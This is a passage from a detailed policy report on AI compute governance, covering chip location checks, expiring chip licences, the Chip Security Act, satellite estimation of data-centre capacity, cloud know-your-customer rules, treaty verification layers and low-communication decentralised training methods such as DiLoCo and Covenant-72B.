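An inspector could also check a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save the weights at intervals and record the data used in between. The inspector would then pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training and check that the weights match. Repeating a thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP run described earlier would cost about $390,000 in chip rental. A match is evidence that the recorded training took place, but the developer could have trained a second model on other chips without recording it.

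To rule that out, an inspector needs a reliable count of the work every chip has done. The H100 already has counters that can track this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A stronger design, called FlexHEG, would put a separate security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure and have it monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Nobody has yet shown how much that would slow the chip down.

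### Licences that expire

Under "offline licensing", a chip starts with an allowance of operations and stops or slows down when it has used it up. It then needs a new licence signed by a regulator or another authority. Each licence is for one specific chip and includes a fresh random number, so the owner can't copy it to other chips or use it twice. The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection, because staff can bring the licence on a memory stick. If the chip keeps running, that shows the authority approved more computing, but it doesn't show what the owner used the computing for.

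In the earlier example, each of the 100,000 H100s performs 10^21 operations in 29 days. With an allowance of 10^20, each chip would need a new licence about every three days. If the authority refused the first renewal and the chips dropped to 1% of their speed, as in one proposed design, the rest of the run would take about seven years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "controllable pause button" because it works even after the owner has installed the chips. But the counter includes operations for both training and inference, so the same refusal would also slow any service that used those chips.

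The most detailed design that Ansari reviews, by the compute-security researcher James Petrie, spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block uses about 40,000 transistors and controls a piece of essential circuitry. Together, 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, but Ansari doubts that a block of 40,000 transistors has enough room for defences against power analysis and voltage attacks.

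Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence. A licence that controls the whole chip is riskier. Thieves who stole the signing key could license every smuggled chip, and legitimate data centres would stop working if the licensing authority's systems failed for long enough. Foreign governments would also have to accept that another country could switch off their AI. Requiring several governments to approve each licence would limit that power, but one government might then stop everyone's chips by withholding approval.

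### Limits on connecting chips

A chip could also restrict its own connections, exchanging data at full speed with partners on an approved list and only slowly with any others. BIS once asked for comments on a limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group, whereas an H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second. The aim is to let customers buy chips for ordinary use without being able to combine thousands of them into a training cluster.

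Such a limit would slow today's usual training methods. A full update of the 900-billion-parameter model described earlier is 1.8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If each group splits the update among 256 chips, each chip sends 7 gigabytes, which takes 7 seconds at the limit. Waiting for this after every ten-second training step would make the run 70% longer, but exchanging updates only every hundred steps would make it less than 1% longer.

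Ansari quotes doubts about the long-term value of connection limits. A limit built into the chip would be stricter than the connection test that BIS dropped from its export rules in 2023, but better training methods could make it ineffective before the new chips were in wide use.

### What works on today's chips

Ansari lists 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. The list is broader than features inside chips and includes export controls and inspections. Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale:

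- Currently deployable: a working prototype or production system exists.
- Near-term: engineers still have work to do, but no basic research.
- Requires R&D: the idea is technically plausible, but no working prototype exists.
- Speculative: there is a concept without a clear way to build it.

Ansari's summary rates eight mechanisms as deployable now in at least one form: cloud billing records, software that recognises AI workloads, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspections, cloud providers' control over customers, export controls, and laws that require reports on training compute. The main text also puts controls on chipmaking equipment partly in this group, which would make nine mechanisms, none of which is built into an AI chip.

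| Mechanism | Rating | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Location from timed replies | Near-term | New software and landmark servers |
| Attestation with existing commercial features | Near-term | Recent data-centre chips such as the H100 |
| Attestation of a large training run | Requires R&D | Secure support across whole clusters |
| Reliable counts of operations | Requires R&D | New chip designs |
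| Licences that stop or slow a chip | Requires R&D | New chip designs |
| Connection limits inside the chip | Speculative | New chip designs |
| Approval by several governments | Speculative | New chip designs and an agreement between governments |

The rating for location looks cautious, given the H100 demonstrations. Avellar and Grunewald think a system could be in place in about a year, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests two to four years, perhaps because a treaty would need a system that could withstand cheating by a state.

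New chip designs will take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before the new chips are common enough. If chip companies started in early 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and early 2035. China may have good alternatives by then, and chips without restrictions would appeal to any buyer who disliked the rules.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

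The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, covers only location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

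The mechanism can be outside the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and timed signals as options. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, BIS must receive a report after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. The report must also include any evidence of tampering. Commerce could require stronger mechanisms later, but Rehman calculates that this might take about four years.

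Rehman mainly objects that the text provides for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones. A smuggler who knows the date has time to bring chips back or set up replicas. The allegations in the Super Micro case make this a serious weakness, although Commerce could fix it by choosing timed signals or ordering unannounced visits.

An earlier text of the bill says nothing in it requires a mechanism that might hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing means disabling a chip outside a permitted area. The clause CAIS Action Fund quotes says only that the bill doesn't require such features, although the group says the bill forbids them. Commerce couldn't use the act to demand expiring licences, but a manufacturer could add them voluntarily.

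As of 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was part of the House's final text of the annual defence bill but not yet law. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that the House Rules Committee was due to consider the text that day, before final votes in both chambers. Negotiators may have changed the March terms, but if the one-year deadline survives and the defence bill becomes law in December 2026, the first requirements must be in place by December 2027.

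The proposal targets data-centre chips but could also cover a few consumer products. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the 2025 bill covers chips in two export categories, 3A090 and 4A090. The first includes any chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, even one sold for gaming. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card scores about 5,300, so the 2025 wording would cover its export. A phone's AI processor typically scores a few hundred and would not be covered. The proposals for expiring licences and connection limits also focus on data-centre chips, and none would put these controls in ordinary phones or laptops.

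### The case against tracking, and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. Foster has an interest in the bill, so his recollection is weak evidence by itself, but the H100 demonstrations support it. The industry's doubts about scale are more convincing, since a few successful demonstrations can't show how often a worldwide system would raise false alarms.

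Those alarms could be a serious burden for BIS, which is already short of staff. If it oversaw 3 million chips abroad and one in a thousand missed its weekly check because of repairs or a network fault, it would receive 3,000 false alarms a week. The time allowed for repairs would remove many of them, and CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for tracking each chip even when it changes owners. BIS would still need people to investigate the rest.

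Critics also fear that tracking would create a security hole. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund replies that timed location checks would use attestation features the chips already have and couldn't change how a chip runs. That seems mostly right. Any new software can contain mistakes, but a program that signs a number is much less dangerous than one that can turn off a data centre. The security objection is far stronger against expiring licences, which exist so that chips can be disabled.

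On surveillance, CAIS Action Fund argues that the location data are coarse and would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that data-centre operators already collect each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about a customer's work than a rough location. But rules about who holds the data can change. Rehman notes that the March text lets Commerce record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and argues that keeping this record should be compulsory because it would help to verify a future treaty. Customers who worry about American surveillance would probably see such a record as a reason to buy elsewhere.

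China has already used such worries against Nvidia. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chip. Industry groups fear that other buyers will share these suspicions and turn to Huawei, though few can do so soon because Huawei's output is limited. CAIS Action Fund argues that tracking could increase sales, since the US government would have less reason to restrict exports to whole regions. Tracking could appeal to buyers in Malaysia or Thailand, who now need licences for advanced chips, but only if BIS eased that requirement for chips it could track.

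Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. This objection has become stronger since November 2026, when BIS began to restrict chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a company in Shenzhen uses a chip in Singapore, the chip would pass every location check because it hasn't moved. Officials would have to look at the data centre's customer records to find out who is using it.

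The March text covers future exports, not chips already sold, and the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install tracking software on it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that uncontrolled chips will make up a shrinking share of the total once new ones have controls built in. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips in use today will provide about 6% of it in three years. But those chips will still be able to do as much work as they do now. 1% of the chips in the world in January 2026 could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in under three weeks, so governments would need some other way to monitor large groups of older chips for as long as they keep running.

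## Monitoring data centres and cloud customers

Outsiders can look for a large data centre without anyone's permission, even if its chips don't report their location. They can't see who is using the chips or for what, so a government that wants to know has to get records from the companies that own or rent out the hardware. Compliance with a treaty between rivals is even harder to check, because each side has to assume that the other may falsify its records.

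### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres, most of them American. Its researchers usually learn of a site from the news, a company announcement or a social media post, and then look for it in satellite images. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of backup diesel generators, and a substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are good enough to show when land was cleared. To count the fans on a cooling unit, the researchers buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

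Permit records can provide details that aren't visible in the images. Backup generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air permit, and the application can give the number of generators and their capacity. Some applications include blueprints of buildings that don't exist yet.

To estimate a site's capacity, the researchers start with the cooling equipment. It has to carry away nearly all the power the computers draw, so it sets a rough ceiling on the computing inside. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space and its fans. Then

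IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. If the researchers don't know which chips a data centre contains, they assume the owner installed the ones it had bought a quarter earlier.

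For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, close to the figure of about 212 calculated from the water flow stated in a permit. Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and product specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two. Where the researchers had another figure to compare with, the model came within about 25% of it, but they had tuned the model on those cases, so it is probably less accurate on others.

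Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

### A worked example in Texas

OpenAI uses a data centre in Abilene, Texas, whose chips belong to Oracle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each of the site's eight buildings at 103 megawatts, enough for about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or 127,000 H100-equivalents. The whole campus therefore has 824 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 1.02 million H100-equivalents.

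Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power each building needs, including cooling and other overheads. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147. Eight buildings would therefore need about 1.2 gigawatts, within a range of 1.1 to 1.5. Abilene is unusually well documented. If the cooling units were the only evidence, the factor of 1.4 would give a range of 590 to 1,150 megawatts of IT power, or 730,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

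In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six buildings, totalling 618 megawatts, had been delivered. That is exactly 103 megawatts per building, the figure given by Crusoe, the company that built the site. The match is weak evidence for the figure, because it mostly shows that two business partners agree.

Dates are harder to establish than power. Epoch AI estimated that the third and fourth buildings were running by 23 May 2026, while Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that they still weren't online in June. Epoch AI extrapolated the start date for the last two buildings, 1 November. Building 8 looked about as finished in March as building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed it would take the same seven months to start up. But building 3 took seven months only if it started in April. If it started in late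 May or June, the same reasoning gives a start date of late November or December for building 8, and the campus may have had only 618 megawatts when Epoch AI listed it at 824.

Signs of activity can help establish when a data centre was operating. At Huawei's Horinger site, Epoch AI looked for water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars, and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images.

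Errors of this size hardly matter for following the industry, but they matter more for enforcing a rule, as do undiscovered sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and acknowledges that many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing. Ansari notes that even at a known site, an observer can't tell AI training from climate simulation by looking at power use. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way.

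### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows who pays, which chips the customer rents and for how long, and how those chips are connected. It can also measure the power they draw and the amount of data they exchange. Providers already collect most of this for billing and to detect fraud, so a reporting duty would need little new technology.

A provider can use these records to work out the most computation a customer could have done. Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the European threshold for systemic risk. The provider can't tell from the rental alone whether the customer trained one very large model, trained twenty smaller ones or spent the time answering users' questions.

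Patterns of power use and network traffic help identify AI training, since chips that train together exchange data at regular intervals. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work, and they are less accurate when a customer spreads a training run over several providers. They would also flag honest customers by mistake. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the classifier misclassified 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs.

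The provider learns nothing this way about the training data, the purpose of the model, or whether a customer is removing the safety training from someone else's model. It would have to read the workload to find out, and cloud companies sell features such as Confidential Computing so that customers can prevent that.

### Know-your-customer rules

Banks have to verify who their customers are and, when a customer is a company, who ultimately owns it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for American cloud companies, which would have had to identify foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule had not been finalised a year later, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for its AI provisions.

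BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, an export regulation issued in January 2025, told cloud providers to treat it as a red flag if they were helping a company from outside a short list of countries to train a model whose weights were subject to the controls. BIS never enforced the rule, but Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) found that the government was applying many of the rule's know-your-customer conditions through individual licences and deals with particular countries.

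The American requirements in force in December 2026 still come from export controls. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) advises exporters to trace the ultimate owners of their customers, wherever those customers operate. Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required data centres to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Under BIS's January rule, a Chinese data centre that wants H200 chips must also limit what its own customers train and run.

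The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose products or posts for users, but this exemption will be hard to enforce. A data centre operator in Singapore that rents chips to a Chinese online retailer can verify the retailer's name and owners from documents. Those documents don't show whether the chips are recommending products or training a language model, so the operator has to trust the customer, rely on traffic patterns or inspect the workload.

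Customers can also divide their rentals between providers. BIS counts linked data centres as one but would probably count two unconnected providers separately, and neither provider can see the other's records. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without access to the customer's data or code. A regulator would still have to combine the counts from different providers.

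All these duties concern chips sent abroad. A provider that rents 100,000 chips in Texas to an American start-up has no duty under them to ask what the start-up is building.

### Registering chips and clusters

A regulator can judge whether declarations are complete only if it knows roughly how much hardware exists. A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip, and would be updated after each sale. Cluster registration is simpler, because only the owners of large installations report what they have and where.

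Executive Order 14110 required owners to register clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Hardly anyone owned a cluster that big in 2023, and the requirement ended with the order. A lower threshold would cover more owners, but a developer could still spread a training run over sites that each stay below it.

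Chip registries work best for new chips, because so few companies make them that officials could check the entries against the manufacturers' sales. For the millions of chips already in use, a registry depends on owners reporting them, and owners of smuggled chips won't do so.

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that registered custodians of chips also report how much computing they do, first to a national agency and later also to an international one, which would set limits and could lower them as algorithms improved.

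### A treaty that caps training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose the strictest design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute holds that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By their figures, DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would have banned training it.

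Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, which is stricter than requiring owners to register them. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s need about five years to perform 10^24 operations but 18 days to perform 10^22. An owner with that many could therefore carry out a small run without approval but would find it very hard to complete a banned one.

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts, no more than a few homes might use on a cold evening, so satellites cannot help find them. Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Once inspectors found the chips, they would at first need continuing physical access to check how owners used them.

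Better algorithms would soon make the hardware limit useless. If they improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a single H100 could do more after three years than 16 do now. Scher and colleagues therefore conclude that the treaty must also restrict research into more capable general AI and include interviews with the researchers involved, who may number in the tens of thousands. They say they are "not excited about" this step.

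### How an inspector would check a limit

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), most of whom were at the research organisation RAND, examine how rivals could check compliance with whatever rule governments choose. Their scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so it would not cover a 16-chip cluster.

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP, and a country declares a data centre with 20,000 H100s. The country says that over 90 days the site trained one model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens and otherwise served users. Inspectors would have to establish four things.

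1. *The declared run took place as described.* They repeat randomly chosen parts of it, as described earlier.
2. *The run was within the limit.* By the 6ND rule it took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so it was.
3. *The site did nothing else that broke the rules.* At 40% utilisation it could perform 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which leaves room for five forbidden runs. To exclude even one, the inspectors must account for the site's computing to within about 16%.
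4. *The country has no undeclared sites.* About 3,250 H100s could complete a forbidden run in the same 90 days.

The third task gets harder as sites grow. A campus the size of Abilene could do about 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, so leaving 0.3% of them unexplained would be enough to hide a forbidden run. A power meter can be that precise, but no one can yet estimate operations from power use with anything like that accuracy.

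The fourth looks even harder. The servers for 3,250 H100s draw about 4 megawatts, far below the size that Epoch AI tracks well, and the chips are roughly 0.02% of the world's stock. A chip count would have to be almost perfect to rule them out.

A state that cheats will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting a violation in each of the first three tasks but 30% in the fourth, their chance of catching a cheating state would be about 30%. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent ways of completing each task, and they describe six layers of verification.

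| Layer | What inspectors gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed logs of what each chip ran | A supplier or owner may have tampered with the chip |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | A separate estimate of how much the site computed | Small violations fall within the margin of error |
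| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Prepared witnesses can lie |
| National intelligence | Evidence about hidden sites | Hard to show to other countries |

If the host country altered its chips to sign false logs, network taps that both sides had examined could still record the traffic typical of training. If its engineers also fed the taps false data, the declared work would still have to match the power readings and the results inspectors got when they repeated parts of it on computers they trusted. A secret site would have none of this equipment, so inspectors would have to rely on informants and spies, or notice that chips had gone missing from declared sites.

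The layers that rely on people could start soon, but Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. Independence seems an optimistic assumption for whistleblowing and interviews, because a government that can scare its engineers out of reporting a secret project can usually also make them lie about it.

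### Where governments stand

No government has agreed to anything like this. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said they also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

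None of these accounts includes verification. An incident channel could save lives in a crisis, but it works only if each side chooses to use it honestly.

The British prime minister's office announced on 30 November that Britain would pursue a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. "Independent checks" could mean international inspectors in data centres. It seems more likely to mean that companies let outside groups test their models before release, as several already do, because about twenty governments would have to accept the agreement.

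### Privacy, secrets and state power

Registering the largest sites would reduce privacy only slightly, since anyone can already look up Abilene's power supply and construction dates. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but also that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Records of how chips are used are more sensitive. A competitor who learned that a laboratory had moved 50,000 chips from serving customers to training could guess when its next model was due, and inspectors who copied the weights would have the model itself. Baker and colleagues propose running the tests on computers that both sides have secured and releasing only a small result, such as pass or fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.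 However, its pilot assumed that the company would cooperate, while testing under a treaty would have to work even if states tried to steal the computers' contents or fake the result.

The most serious worry is that a government could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers could all serve an authoritarian state. They reply that the present course is worse, because the first people to control a superintelligent system, perhaps fewer than ten, could gain unrivalled power. This argument depends on the prediction that superintelligence is coming soon. Someone who expects that may reasonably accept inspectors in every laboratory with three servers, but anyone who doubts it would be accepting state supervision of ordinary university research for very little benefit.

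There is a good case for less intrusive measures even without that prediction. Governments could register clusters of several thousand chips and have cloud providers report only a customer's identity and total chip-hours. Officials would know who was able to train a frontier model, and they would need to inspect a workload only when they had a specific reason and a court's approval. These measures would be enough for domestic law, but they would not reassure Washington or Beijing about the other's secret sites. Without that reassurance, neither is likely to accept a binding limit on its own training.

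## Training spread across many sites

Inspectors can most easily find a large training run when it takes place in one huge building. Developers have mostly trained that way because their chips must exchange a lot of data quickly. But since 2023, researchers have developed methods that need far less communication, and groups of strangers have used them to train language models over the internet. The largest such run on record used about a thousandth of the compute of a leading commercial model. Frontier training is therefore still easy to find, but smaller runs are becoming much harder to govern.

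### Why ordinary training needs fast links

When many chips train one model, each group of chips usually holds its own copy and works on a different part of the text. After every step, the groups average the changes they calculated and all apply the result, so the copies stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips in a data centre do this several times a second.

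The changes amount to one number for each weight, so every step requires an exchange about as large as the model. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, that is 20 gigabytes. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model of this size, INTELLECT-1, on servers with eight H100s each, which took about 23 seconds per step. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits per second and would need 44 minutes to send the update once, so the chips would be idle 99% of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model as large as DeepSeek's V3 over such connections would take about 5,000 years.

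### How low-communication training works

The simplest remedy is for each site to take many steps alone before it contacts the others. In "local SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights in small steps), the sites then average their weights and carry on. Google DeepMind improved on this in 2023 with DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes it as a method for "islands" of chips with poor connections between them. One round works like this:

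1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps, such as 100.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. They use the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and two sites end the round with 0.44 and 0.48. The weight fell by 0.06 at one site and 0.02 at the other, an average of 0.04, so local SGD would set the shared weight to 0.46. DiLoCo adds momentum, so if earlier rounds also lowered this weight, it falls slightly below 0.46. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

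With 100 steps per round, the 10-billion-parameter model sends its 20 gigabytes once every 38 minutes instead of every 23 seconds. Average traffic falls from 7 gigabits per second to 70 megabits per second, but the data still has to move all at once. INTELLECT-1 used rounds of this length and sent only one byte per number, and its servers still spent about eight minutes of each round waiting for the exchange.

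Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, shortens the wait by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them one at a time while training continues. With 20 fragments, the example model would send 1 gigabyte every five steps. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, also stops the sites from waiting for one another. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and lets a site that broke down rejoin later. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, which meant one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. Decoupled DiLoCo kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

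Sites can also compress what they send. A method called SparseLoCo divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The site adds what it didn't send to the next round, so small changes are eventually sent too.

Spreading training across sites lowers a model's quality, because copies that learn from different text diverge, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to match its quality.

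Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no such effect with eight sites and models of up to 9 billion parameters. Both findings could be right. The Chinchilla formula given earlier predicts a loss of about 2.17 for their largest model, and a 1.5-fold cut in compute would raise it by only 0.03, which would be hard to detect on ordinary benchmarks.

### One company, several data centres

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest calling training "distributed" when a company links its own sites and "decentralised" when a community pools chips. Discussions of these methods often confuse the two. The difference matters because a regulator can easily find the company but may not find anyone in charge of the community.

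Large companies already train models across more than one building. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google did so for Gemini 2.5, and that Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres 1,000 km apart. The article also describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The run would need 4,800 km of dedicated fibre, which would add less than 1% to construction costs. Each training step would take about five seconds and each exchange between sites less than a quarter of a second, so the run would take at most 5% longer, even with ordinary training methods.

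Low-communication methods make such links much cheaper. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. In real experiments, models trained with the method scored 64.1% on average, compared with 64.4% for those trained the ordinary way.

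Spreading training across many sites hardly weakens oversight of frontier developers. Sites of several hundred megawatts are visible from space, and laws that count the total compute behind a model apply wherever the chips are. Developers could more easily avoid a rule that counted only the compute at each site.

The bigger effect is that electricity limits training less. A company that can't get a gigawatt in one county can ask for smaller connections in several, so local refusals would slow training even less than the earlier comparison of sites suggested. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses, which are simpler to run, and to split training only when they can't find enough power in one place.

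### Volunteers who pool their chips

Covenant-72B is the largest public training run by independent participants as of March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Covenant-72B* that anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join without approval. A program scored each contribution by how much it improved the model's predictions, and a blockchain-based system rewarded useful work. At least 70 participants joined over the whole run, and about 17 contributed to an average round. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time training.

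Lidin and colleagues say this worked with connections of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Their figures seem inconsistent. At the stated compression, each update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. If they meant megabytes, the 70 seconds would make sense, but the participants would have had fast business connections rather than ordinary home ones.

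The table compares the run with two earlier ones and with leading models of the time. The figure for Grok 4 is Epoch AI's estimate from 2025, so the gap in March 2026 was probably larger than the last row shows.

| Run | Who could join | Training compute (FLOP) | Leading model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters, 2024 | Approved participants, up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 630 times |
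| Consilience, 40 billion parameters, 2025 | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10^23 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B, 72.7 billion parameters, 2026 | Anyone with the hardware | 4.8 × 10^23 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 times |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B was therefore almost three years behind in quality. It still did much better than Consilience, which had scored 24.2%, no better than guessing.

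Epoch AI found that decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips. Folding@home, a project that simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, could have completed a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. The hardware behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI site capable of a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Using these two cases as rough limits, Epoch AI estimates that today's networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, and doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade.

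Recent growth looks slower than that trend. Compute rose eightfold in the roughly 15 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B. That is about fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are limited evidence, but the starting point may also be lower than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, while the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 7 × 10^16.

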